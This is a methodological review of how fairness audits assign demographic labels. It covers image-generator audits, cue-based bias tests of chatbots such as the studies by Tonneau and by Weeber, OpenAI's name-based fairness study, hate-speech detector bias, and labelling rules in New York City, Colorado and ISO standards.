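*ContextBias* (2026) used 1,200 images from four generators. Three annotators rated how common various attributes were in sets of ten images. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.91, and the automatic system's agreement with their consensus was 0.82. This test suits an audit that reports shares, but it may hide mistakes about individual faces that cancel out within a set.

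In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues at TikTok (2025) audited nine image generators with 246 prompts on topics such as work, wealth and crime. They labelled gender with an existing classifier, relying on its reported precision of over 95%. For skin tone, they built their own classifier and tested it on generated faces that people had labelled on the Monk scale, counting a label as correct if it was within one shade. Its precision was 0.90, compared with 0.36 for an older method that averages the skin's pixels. The new classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other faces from the same collection.

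The gender findings would hold even with a more accurate classifier. On a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (a single gender), Jin and colleagues set the limit for fairness at 0.2, and the least skewed generator, DALL-E 3, scored 0.36. A classifier that misclassified a tenth of the images of one gender could inflate that score by at most 0.1, so the corrected score would still be at least 0.26.

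### Models that check other models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labels people in the kind of web images used to train image generators. It covers about 200 million detected people, with labels for perceived gender and seven categories of race or ethnicity. The classifiers that assigned these labels scored 97.2% on gender and 87.4% on race, but they were tested on held-out images for which three vision-language models had agreed on the label (for one small gender category, agreement between two was sometimes enough). The scores therefore measure agreement with those models, mostly on easier cases.

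Two people then labelled 648 of the pictures. On race, the classifier's average agreement with them was 0.638 (kappa), and their agreement with each other was 0.654. By this test the classifier is about as good as a person, but two people would also often disagree. The classifier gave race as "unclear" for more than half of the detected people.

The project also tested whether gender skew in web data explains the skew in generated images. For each of several thousand words, such as occupations, it compared the share of women in matching web pictures with the share in 100 images from Stable Diffusion. The shares in the web pictures predicted about 64% of the variation in the generated ones. However, InternVL labelled gender in the generated images and was also one of the three models used to produce the labels for the web pictures. The web classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing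 when most of the person was hidden. If InternVL does the same, uniforms could skew both shares in the same direction and strengthen the correlation between them.

### Using the prompt as the truth

Some researchers avoid using human annotators by prompting the generator for a particular group and treating that group as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this for 1,832 faces. FairFace's classifier matched the requested race for 95.7% of them, CLIP for 95.3%, and DeepFace, another face classifier, for 88%.

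However, an auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the generator drew the wrong person or the classifier misread the right one. Jin and colleagues ran almost the same comparison and counted every mismatch as the generator's error, which gave an average error of 67% for skin tone and 3% for gender.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used FairFace's classifier to label 56,000 faces from eight generators. They tested the classifier on real faces from the Chicago Face Database and on generated faces whose group had been requested, and they showed 300 generated faces to 19 people. The raters recognised 96% of the faces requested as Asian, 97% of the Black ones and 89% of the White ones, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, and labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. *Embedding Arithmetic*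 (2026) reports that FairFace also often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian.

Wei and colleagues merged the three groups into "Others", which makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect a generator that draws Indian faces and never Latino ones. Their finding that four of the eight generators produced no young Black women in 1,000 faces each is much more reliable, because people rarely misidentify Black faces.

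Wei and colleagues also found that prompts for negative emotions, such as disgust, produced more faces labelled White than neutral prompts did, while prompts for happy people produced fewer. In the validation set, FairFace recognised 80% of the disgusted faces requested as White but only 70% of the happy ones. This difference would push the count in the same direction as the shift, although Wei and colleagues take it as evidence that the classifier did not cause the shift. If a generator drew 60% White faces under both prompts, FairFace would, at these rates, correctly label 48% of all the disgusted faces as White and 42% of all the happy ones. Classifier error could therefore explain part of the shift.

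### Three labellers, one set of images

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draw a wider range of people. The researchers generated 3,200 images of people in various occupations with each version of the model and labelled them with CLIP, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace. The scores below range from 0, if only one of five racial categories appeared, to 1, if all five were equally common.

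| Version of the generator | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Trained with a reward for each image separately | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| Trained with a reward for rarer categories | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Onoda and colleagues' method | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

The second version does better than the original with labels from either CLIP or FairFace, but not with labels from Qwen. On the images that all three labeled the same way, it does worse, at 0.251 against the original's 0.284.

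The choice of labeller can also change how the methods rank. When the prompts asked for candid photos of people at work, Onoda and colleagues' method ranked third of the four with CLIP's labels, scoring 0.555 against 0.563 for the best, but first by a clear margin with Qwen's and FairFace's labels. The test ran each method only once, so the small differences with CLIP's labels could be due to chance.

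CLIP and FairFace also disagreed about gender. CLIP's labels split the original generator's images about 51/49 between the genders, and FairFace's split them about 59/41. FairFace found no face in 4.4% of the images, but these can't explain the whole gap. Even if they all showed the same gender, CLIP's labels would split the rest only about 53/47. In the test with requested groups, both classifiers had matched the requested gender more than 99% of the time.

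Pairs of labellers agreed on race with a kappa of only 0.37 to 0.45 for images from the original generator, compared with at least 0.85 for the classifiers in the test where prompts named the group. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the images came from different generators and kappa tends to be lower when one category dominates. But a generator prompted for an Asian man probably produces a more typical face than one prompted for an underwriter, so tests that name the group in the prompt are likely to overstate accuracy on the images that audits count.

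Another problem is that training a generator against one labeller can make its images more diverse by that labeller's labels but not by others. Onoda and colleagues used CLIP's scores as the reward. When they increased the number of images compared at once from 5 to 13, the score rose from 0.664 to 0.703 by CLIP's labels but fell slightly by the other two labellers' labels.

Another weakness of vision-language models is that their answers depend on how a question is worded. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five such models yes-or-no questions about people's personalities, wording each question five ways, and the wording significantly changed the answers. Onoda and colleagues used one of these models, the same version of Qwen2.5-VL, and also asked it yes-or-no questions. Answers about race may depend less on wording than answers about personality,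 but an auditor can easily check by asking in several ways.

Onoda and colleagues left human evaluation for later work, so their results do not show which labeller is closest to what viewers would see. But their method's large gain appears with all three labellers, and on the images where the labellers agreed, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.695.

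## Language models: how a user's group is signalled

A chatbot's only information about its user is the text of the conversation and, in some products, a stored name or notes from earlier chats. Researchers test whether it behaves consistently by varying what this information reveals about the user's group, and they call each signal of the group a demographic cue.

Each common cue corresponds to a source of group labels:

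| Cue | Example | Corresponding label source |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | A stored note that the user is a Black woman | Self-report |
| First name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | Perception, from the name |
| Dialect | "I done had" in place of "I have had" | Perception, from the writing |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat by someone who stated their race in a survey | Self-report for the researcher, but the model sees only the chat |
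| The model's own guess | Its answer when asked for the user's race | Inference |

### One group, four cues

Most studies use a single cue and treat the result as a finding about the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of cue matters. It compares Black with white users and women with men, all in the United States.

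The researchers started with 501 questions from Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. In one, a user has lost weight for no clear reason and asks whether to see a doctor. Another user describes a job offer and asks what salary to request, and a third asks whether an employer who doesn't pay overtime is breaking the law. The right answers do not depend on race or gender. The researchers expanded these into 4,440 health, 5,000 salary and 5,000 legal questions by combining symptoms, jobs and legal problems with different wordings and cities. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or a dollar amount.

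The cues were:

- **Names.** The researchers took 200 first names from each of three published lists, 50 for each combination of race and gender.
- **Dialect.** A language model rewrote every question in African American Vernacular English. A native speaker checked all 546 pieces of text from which the questions were built and corrected two.
- **Past conversations.** These came from two collections of chats by people who had reported their race and gender.
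- **Explicit statements.** A stored note described the user in one of 23 ways, such as "a Black male".

This produced 14.8 million prompts for three models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They correlated these shifts across questions, so a correlation of 1 would mean that two cues affected the questions in the same pattern. The average correlation was about 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled different groups, and about 0.66 when different types of cue signalled the same group. The type of cue therefore changed the answers more than the group did.

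Cues of the same type agreed well, with a correlation of 0.99 between name lists and 0.92 between the two sets of conversations. Correlations between different types were lower, at 0.84 for names and explicit statements, about 0.7 for past conversations and other cues, and 0.49 for dialect and other cues.

Some of this pattern comes from how the shifts are calculated. Every shift is measured against the same uncued answers, of which there was one per question for GPT-5.2 and three for the other models. The shift for Black names averages a hundred times as many cued answers. If a model ignored all cues and answered "yes" at random half the time, chance variation in the uncued answers would dominate the shifts for both Black and white names, and those shifts would correlate at about 0.99. Dialect has only one wording per question, so the shifts for names and dialect would correlate at about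 0.70.

The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the models treat the two groups alike. The evidence that results differ between cues is stronger. Dialect's 0.49 is lower than chance alone would produce. Past conversations provided as many answers per question as names did, so chance can explain little of the difference between their results and those for names.

### Gaps that change direction

For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For health and legal questions the outcome is the share of "yes" answers, and for salary questions it is the amount suggested.

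| Advice | Model | Lowest and highest ratio across cues | Cues that disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 5 of 8 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1 of 8 |
| Health | OLMo 2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 5 of 8 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 3 of 8 |
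| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 1 of 8 |
| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 4 of 8 |

In eight of the nine rows, all but OLMo 2 on health, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. For gender, the direction also reversed in eight of nine cases. A test with a single cue contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine rows and past conversations in five, but names rarely did.

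Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit using one cue would get the direction of a gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. This is somewhat too strong, because their count also includes cues that showed no difference where most cues showed one. The majority is also an imperfect standard, because three of the seven or eight cues are lists of names, which nearly always agree with one another and so strongly influence the majority result.

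Most of the gaps are also small. For Llama 3.1's legal advice, the "reversal" is between a ratio of 0.950 and one that rounds to 1.000. A slight change in the test can reverse a gap that is close to zero. The largest effect in the table is harder to dismiss. OLMo 2 suggested salaries 8% lower when the question was in dialect, or $6,400 less for an $80,000 job.

### Why the cues differ

Tonneau and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that some cues tell the model much more about the user's race than others do. They asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown, and counted how often it recognised users with a Black cue as Black:

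| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Past conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

This can produce something like attenuation. Suppose a model treats users it believes to be Black 10 points worse than everyone else, and nothing else about users affects how it treats them. If it recognises 10% of Black users by their names and never mistakes a white user for a Black one, a test that uses names to signal race would measure a gap of 1 point. That is the correct gap for users who reveal only a name, but it greatly underestimates the gap for users who state their race.

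The other explanation is that cues change other features of the prompt besides the user's apparent group. A past conversation makes the prompt four to seven times as long and raises its reading level by about five school grades. Dialect lowers the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade. Across all prompts, the type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level.

The researchers then compared answers to the same question using regressions that included the race the cue was meant to signal, the race the model guessed and the reading level. Reading level had a significant effect in all nine combinations of task and model. Guessed race had a significant effect in seven, and in each of those its effect was larger than that of the intended race. GPT-5.2, for example, suggested $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black, but $238 more when the cue was meant to signal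 a Black user. But its guesses made no measurable difference to its health and legal advice.

OLMo 2 guessed "Black" almost only when the prompt stated it, so its "guessed race" effect is mostly the effect of stating race explicitly.

A cue can also change a model's answers without changing its stated guess about the user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet compared with standard English, it was 8% more likely to recommend a doctor and 4% more likely to answer "yes" to legal questions, and it suggested lower salaries. An audit that checks only the model's guesses would miss these differences, which affect people who write in dialect whether or not the model associates the dialect with a race.

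Tonneau and colleagues compared African American Vernacular English with standard English, without a matched white dialect, so some of the effect they found may be a response to informal writing in general. They allowed only one-word or numerical answers, so the results don't cover tone, explanation or warnings. They turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money. Newer models have since replaced all three that they tested.

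### Cues that correlate but lead to different findings

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result about correlation. They collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. Their six cues for age, gender and race were a name or an explicit statement, each placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the instructions a product gives the model beforehand), and past conversations written either by people or by a language model. The models answered the questions from Kearney and colleagues, judged medical claims and personal disputes, and wrote about political issues.

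Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but they correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts from the uncued answer. Suppose a model suggests salaries of $50,000 for a receptionist, $90,000 for a nurse and $150,000 for an engineer. Signalling the user's group with a name changes these figures by +$300, −$200 and +$100, and stating the group explicitly changes them by −$100, +$400 and −$300. The jobs stay in the same order, so the rank correlation that Weeber and colleagues used is 1, but the ordinary correlation between the two sets of shifts is −0.77. High correlations between answers mostly show that the question affects the answer more than the cue does. Weeber and colleagues' six cues also left out dialect, which diverged most from the other cues in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

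The two studies agree on group differences. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each cue, one for each combination of eight tasks and three traits. Names in the system prompt gave a significant difference between groups in one comparison, human conversations in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. Only two of the nine differences found with human conversations exactly matched a difference found with another cue. The direction of a difference could also change with the cue. On personal disputes and political writing, human conversations often led to higher scores for Black users than for white users, while explicit statements did the reverse.

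Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of the user's group as a request to tailor the answer. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. People seldom state their race or gender before asking about something else, so the researchers warn that tests with explicit statements may exaggerate the differences real users experience.

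Past conversations are more realistic, but the nine differences found with them may be less reliable than they look. The study used five conversations for each group, but its significance test treated the thousands of answers built on them as independent. With so few conversations, topics can differ between groups by chance, and the test would count the effect of topic as an effect of group.

Users state personal details in some settings, and the answers can then differ in ways that matter. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three newer open models 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, each preceded by a short user biography that varied in race, gender and body mass index. The models wrote full answers, which another model graded for seven kinds of risk. Safety differed significantly by all three traits, and most by body mass index.

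Mentioning an eating disorder in the biography raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points. Models should answer differently when a user mentions an eating disorder, so an audit should not require identical treatment. However, people with the same disorder may get less protection if they do not fit the stereotype of a thin white woman.

### Conversations from people who reported their own group

The most realistic method uses real chats and the group each user reported. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a collection in which 1,396 people talked with 21 models and answered a survey about themselves. They placed each conversation before each of their advice questions and tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models did not receive the self-reported labels, which were used only to group the results.

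For some kinds of advice, the models gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models suggested lower salaries for non-white users and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits.

These figures measure how often a difference appears, not how large it is. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would say "yes", so a small change could count as a difference even if the model's answer stayed the same. For medical and legal advice, they also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show. The largest average salary difference was just over $400.

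Their Black-white comparison also reflects differences between regions, because the vast majority of Black participants in PRISM were from Africa. The self-reports are accurate, but the results may not describe Black Americans. Tonneau and colleagues also used PRISM but avoided this problem by including only people in the United States.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the test with three models, added 26,521 conversations by people in India and the United States, and recorded the models' actual answers. Where groups differed significantly, the largest salary gap averaged about $360 across tests and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. By contrast, the suggested salary could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

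The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job searches or travel, predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. If groups tend to discuss different topics, the model can treat them differently without recognising either group. An audit by self-reported label would detect such a gap, but auditors could easily misread its cause. Removing the gap would mean making the advice depend less on unrelated earlier topics, which does not require knowing anyone's group.

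Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' traits from their conversations. It did better on only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency, than always choosing the most common answer would have. For ethnicity it scored 68.4, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 73.2.

### What a model infers but does not say

These results suggest that ordinary conversations reveal little about a user's group. The earlier *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) shows that strongly stereotyped conversations reveal much more, and that asking the model directly is a poor way to find out what it has inferred.

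The researchers wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, a simulated user asked for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. They measured what three small models inferred about the user's group with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict that group from the numbers inside the model as it processes text.

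When asked directly for the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases. But after conversations on topics stereotyped as Asian, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Indirect questions also revealed some inferences. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture after a conversation on topics stereotyped as Asian, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

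Stereotyped topics could outweigh what users had said about themselves. When a user had stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma was affected more widely. When non-binary or white users discussed interests associated with another group, its probe predicted that group more often than the one they had stated.

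The probes are indirect evidence too. The researchers trained them only on users' introductions, and some of the Gemma probes' predictions became more random as neutral conversations went on. Real users also rarely discuss six stereotyped subjects in a row. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* applied probes to real conversations. These probes usually beat the baselines in some later layers of the models, but their scores were low.

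The findings still weaken the interpretation that the wording of dialect alone changed OLMo 2's answers. Tonneau and colleagues relied on the model's stated guess about the user's race, but a model that never says a user is Black may still associate the writing with Black people internally.

Models also differ in how often they guess a user's traits. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer traits of the people who wrote 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed chose white far more often than Black, and male more often than female. Because the models were asked to guess, the test does not show that they do so in ordinary use.

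A model's default guess about a user's race affects the choice of baseline. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly every user without a cue was white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". Comparing Black-cued with uncued questions is therefore close to a Black-white comparison for the first two models, but it may mean something different for GPT-5.2.

### Names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's own test uses names because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time of the research, mostly through its Memory feature. The paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone the chatbot evaluates, such as a job applicant. The researchers took 1.1 million real first messages, had six OpenAI models answer them for users with different names,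 and sorted the requests into 66 tasks.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without knowing which name had received which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Since a model's answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the pairs that went against the stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

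Suppose users ask for project ideas, and the model suggests either teaching or engineering projects. If it suggests each half the time to both women and men, then in 25% of woman-man pairs the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse, so the net rate is zero. If it suggests teaching to 60% of women and 40% of men, those shares are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

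On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Answers for men and women did not differ significantly in quality. For four of the models, the rates were 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training.

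The results also depended on how the model received the name, which could come from Memory or from Custom Instructions, a profile written by the user. Rates from Memory were roughly twice as high as those from Custom Instructions, but the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.94 across tasks, so both methods would rank the tasks in much the same order.

The results for race are less certain because they depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which correlated with human ratings at only 0.67 for comparisons between Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, compared with 0.86 for gender. Overall, Llama and Claude models did not agree with human raters substantially better than GPT-4o did.

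A name is the right cue for this test because the test measures how ChatGPT responds to the names it stores. If a man called Ashley receives answers meant for women, the name's usual association with women explains this better than his own gender does. But the test keeps each user's message fixed, so it cannot detect unequal treatment that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things. Real conversations can reveal such treatment, but they make its cause harder to identify. Eloundou and colleagues report that OpenAI added internal evaluations based on the work to track these biases.

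### A finding that held with two labels

In an older study of hate-speech detection, changing the group label did not change the conclusion. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained models on widely used collections of tweets that people had rated as offensive or not. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when it was in African American English, and also when its author identified as African American.

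Researchers can rarely run the second check, because Twitter accounts do not normally state the owner's race. It requires a collection of tweets by people who have given their race in a survey. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes one with 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people, of whom 374 were Black and 3,184 were non-Hispanic white.

The size of the gap varied more than its direction. Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech* quotes a Vox report that models flagged tweets by African Americans 1.5 times as often as others, and tweets in African American English 2.2 times as often. The smaller gap by author would make sense if the models react mainly to dialect, since many African Americans do not use it in every tweet. Only the 1.5 figure measures the effect on African Americans as a group.

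The two checks agree partly because the bias was already in the training data, where annotators had rated African American English as more offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap et al. told them it was probably in that dialect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), later research found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. An auditor who scored a new model against those ratings would count some of its unfair flags as correct, even if the auditor knew every author's race.

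## Choosing a label source: arguments, laws and standards

Some laws specify which kind of label an auditor must use. Otherwise, an auditor who can get more than one kind has to choose. Most of the debate concerns four claims: self-report should be the standard, the label should match the way the harm arises, inferred labels are good enough to detect a gap, and nobody should infer sensitive traits.

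### Self-report as the standard

People know better than strangers which group they belong to, and they can decline to answer a question about it. Andrus and Villeneuve consider self-identification the label source with the least privacy risk, because people know what information they have given. An annotator or a statistical model can label people without their knowledge or consent.

The main objection to asking people for their group labels is that many don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Companies also have reasons not to ask. Customers may worry about how the company will use their answers, and a company that finds discrimination but has no plan to fix it may face legal liability.

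Another objection is that the same answer means different things in different places. Mickel (2024) gives examples in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. South Africa has a separate category for people of mixed African ancestry whom Americans would usually call Black. In the Dominican Republic, people use "Black" for Haitians, so a Dominican immigrant whom Americans see as Black may not check that box on a US form. An auditor who pools self-reported labels from several countries may therefore combine groups that have little in common.

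Fixed category lists can also hide some groups. US forms have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white, although many do not see themselves as white. An audit that uses those categories cannot show whether a system works worse for this group.

Self-reports also go out of date, and how quickly depends on the trait. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) notes that age changes predictably and gender unpredictably, while race usually stays the same but depends on context. An auditor using a ten-year-old file can add ten years to each person's age but has no similar way to update gender.

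These objections don't give auditors a better label than self-report for measuring misgendering, because the person's own answer determines whether an error occurred. They matter more when the harm comes from how someone else perceives the person.

### Matching the label to the harm

On this view, no label source is best for every audit, and the auditor should label people by whatever the system, or the person discriminating, responds to. That means guests' perceived race when the audit covers Airbnb hosts, self-reported gender for a chatbot that may misgender its user, and measured skin colour for a pulse oximeter.

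Choosing labels by the trait that causes a gap requires the auditor to know the cause before measuring the gap, and finding the cause is often the purpose of the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru found their gaps using skin type, which was probably not the cause. They would not have found those gaps if they had waited until they knew which trait was.

An auditor who doesn't know the cause of a gap can measure it with several labels and compare the results. But the label with the largest gap does not always identify the cause, because random errors shrink the gap more for some labels than others. In Howard and colleagues' simulation, noisy lightness readings made a skin tone effect look like a race effect. The comparison is informative only if the auditor knows roughly how accurate each label is.

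### A face-matching gate at an airport

At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller and software compares the picture with the one stored in the passport. If the two are similar enough, the gate opens. If not, an officer checks the traveller, which delays them. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, sets requirements for estimating and reporting how the performance of biometric systems varies across demographic groups. Such a report requires a group label for everyone in the test.

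Suppose an airport tests a gate on 2,000 volunteers, each using their own passport. Colorimeter readings put 1,000 of them in a darker-skinned group and 1,000 in a lighter-skinned group. The gate wrongly rejects 8% of the darker group and 2% of the lighter group, and nothing else about the volunteers affects the result. Half of the volunteers say they are Black and half say they are white, and 85% of the Black volunteers and 15% of the white volunteers are in the darker group. Half of the volunteers hold one nationality and half hold another, and 60% of the first nationality and 40% of the second are in the darker group.

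Annotators then judge skin tone from the photographs the gate took. The gate rejected 20 lighter-skinned people, and the annotators mislabel 10 of them because their pictures came out dark. They label everyone else correctly.

| Label | Wrongly rejected, first group | Wrongly rejected, second group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured skin colour: darker, lighter | 8.0% | 2.0% | 6.0 |
| Self-reported race: Black, white | 7.1% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
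| Recorded nationality: first, second | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| Perceived skin tone: darker, lighter | 8.9% | 1.0% | 7.9 |

If the airport's contract allows a gap of up to 5 points, the gate passes when groups are defined by self-reported race or nationality and fails when they are defined by measured or perceived skin tone. The gap for perceived skin tone is too large because a dark picture causes both the rejection and the wrong label. Annotators who judged a separate, well-lit photograph would avoid this error.

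Outside a test, the operator would have only the passport, which gives nationality, sex and date of birth but not race. BISG would help little, because it needs a home address and US census tables. An airport that monitors its gates with passport data alone would probably report a gap close to the 1.2 points in the table.

Measured skin colour suits this gate because the test counts wrongly rejected travellers, and poor images cause those rejections. The opposite error, admitting someone who uses another person's passport, may need a different label source. An impostor would choose the passport of someone who looks similar, and software may confuse people who share ancestry for reasons unrelated to skin colour. People from southern India and West Africa can have equally dark skin, so a test that groups travellers by colorimeter reading could miss a problem that affects only one of these populations.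 Self-reported ancestry, or the country of birth that NIST used, would be more likely to reveal such a problem.

### Whether a rough guess is enough

Supporters of inferred labels argue that a rough measurement is better than none. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that companies without group data tend to release a system, wait for individuals to report serious discrimination and then fix the system hastily. Inferred labels let a company check for discrimination before release. Identifying which group is worse off also takes less accurate labels than measuring the size of the gap, as the linked records showed.

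This argument is stronger when the audit finds a gap than when it finds none. If labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, they can only shrink a gap between two groups, so a gap between inferred groups suggests a real one at least as large. An audit that finds no gap may have missed one because its labels are poor. If the errors are related to the outcome, a gap is also weak evidence, because the errors themselves can create it. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing inferred and self-reported labels on a linked sample, as researchers did in a study of IRS audits.

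The argument also depends on the trait being inferred. Wang notes that US neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so an address helps to predict someone's race but is almost no help in predicting their gender. Success at inferring race is no reason to expect similar success with disability or religion.

### Objections to inferring sensitive traits

Inferring people's group labels can harm them even when nobody acts on a wrong guess. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that inference lets whoever holds the data define people without giving them a say. They cite the public backlash against Facebook after people learned that the company had been inferring users' "ethnic affinity". Stored labels can also serve other purposes, such as targeting people for detention or deportation. Self-reported labels carry this risk too, but people who were never asked cannot protect themselves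 by declining to answer.

The categories cause a separate problem. A person who dislikes the options on a form can leave it blank or write a comment, while a model assigns everyone to one of the categories its designers chose. If a company tests only four racial categories, harm to any other group is hard to notice.

Supporters of inference reply that ignoring race does not prevent discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves describe how missing race data hid the particular danger of COVID-19 to Black, Indigenous and Latino communities in the United States until data collection and inference improved.

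Auditors can reduce the harm without giving up measurement. Bogen suggests comparing places instead of people, for example by checking whether a recommendation system favours content from mostly white ZIP codes over content from mostly Black ones. This labels no individual, but it cannot show how the system treats Black users. Auditors can also search for groups of people with unusually bad results, then ask what they have in common. A company that infers race can protect its estimates with encryption, as LinkedIn does.

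These methods address the privacy objection better than the objection to the categories. Encryption can protect a person's estimated race, but the estimate still comes from a fixed list of categories that the person did not choose.

### New York City: no inferred labels

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the software every year and compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance on the law, forbids auditors from using imputed or inferred demographic data. An employer that has too few records can use other employers' records or test data instead.

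Employers must publish the results, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. They can leave a category out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark and requires no action on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ban on inference avoids the errors of BISG but makes missing answers more important. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of its source, so two auditors could build very different test sets for the same software.

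### Colorado and New York State: inferred race for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other traits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft testing rules for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would take the opposite approach to New York City's by requiring insurers to estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.

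For approvals, the insurer would run a regression that may account for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. It would have to investigate further only if a group's approval rate differed from the white rate by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. A similar test for premiums would use a threshold of 5%.

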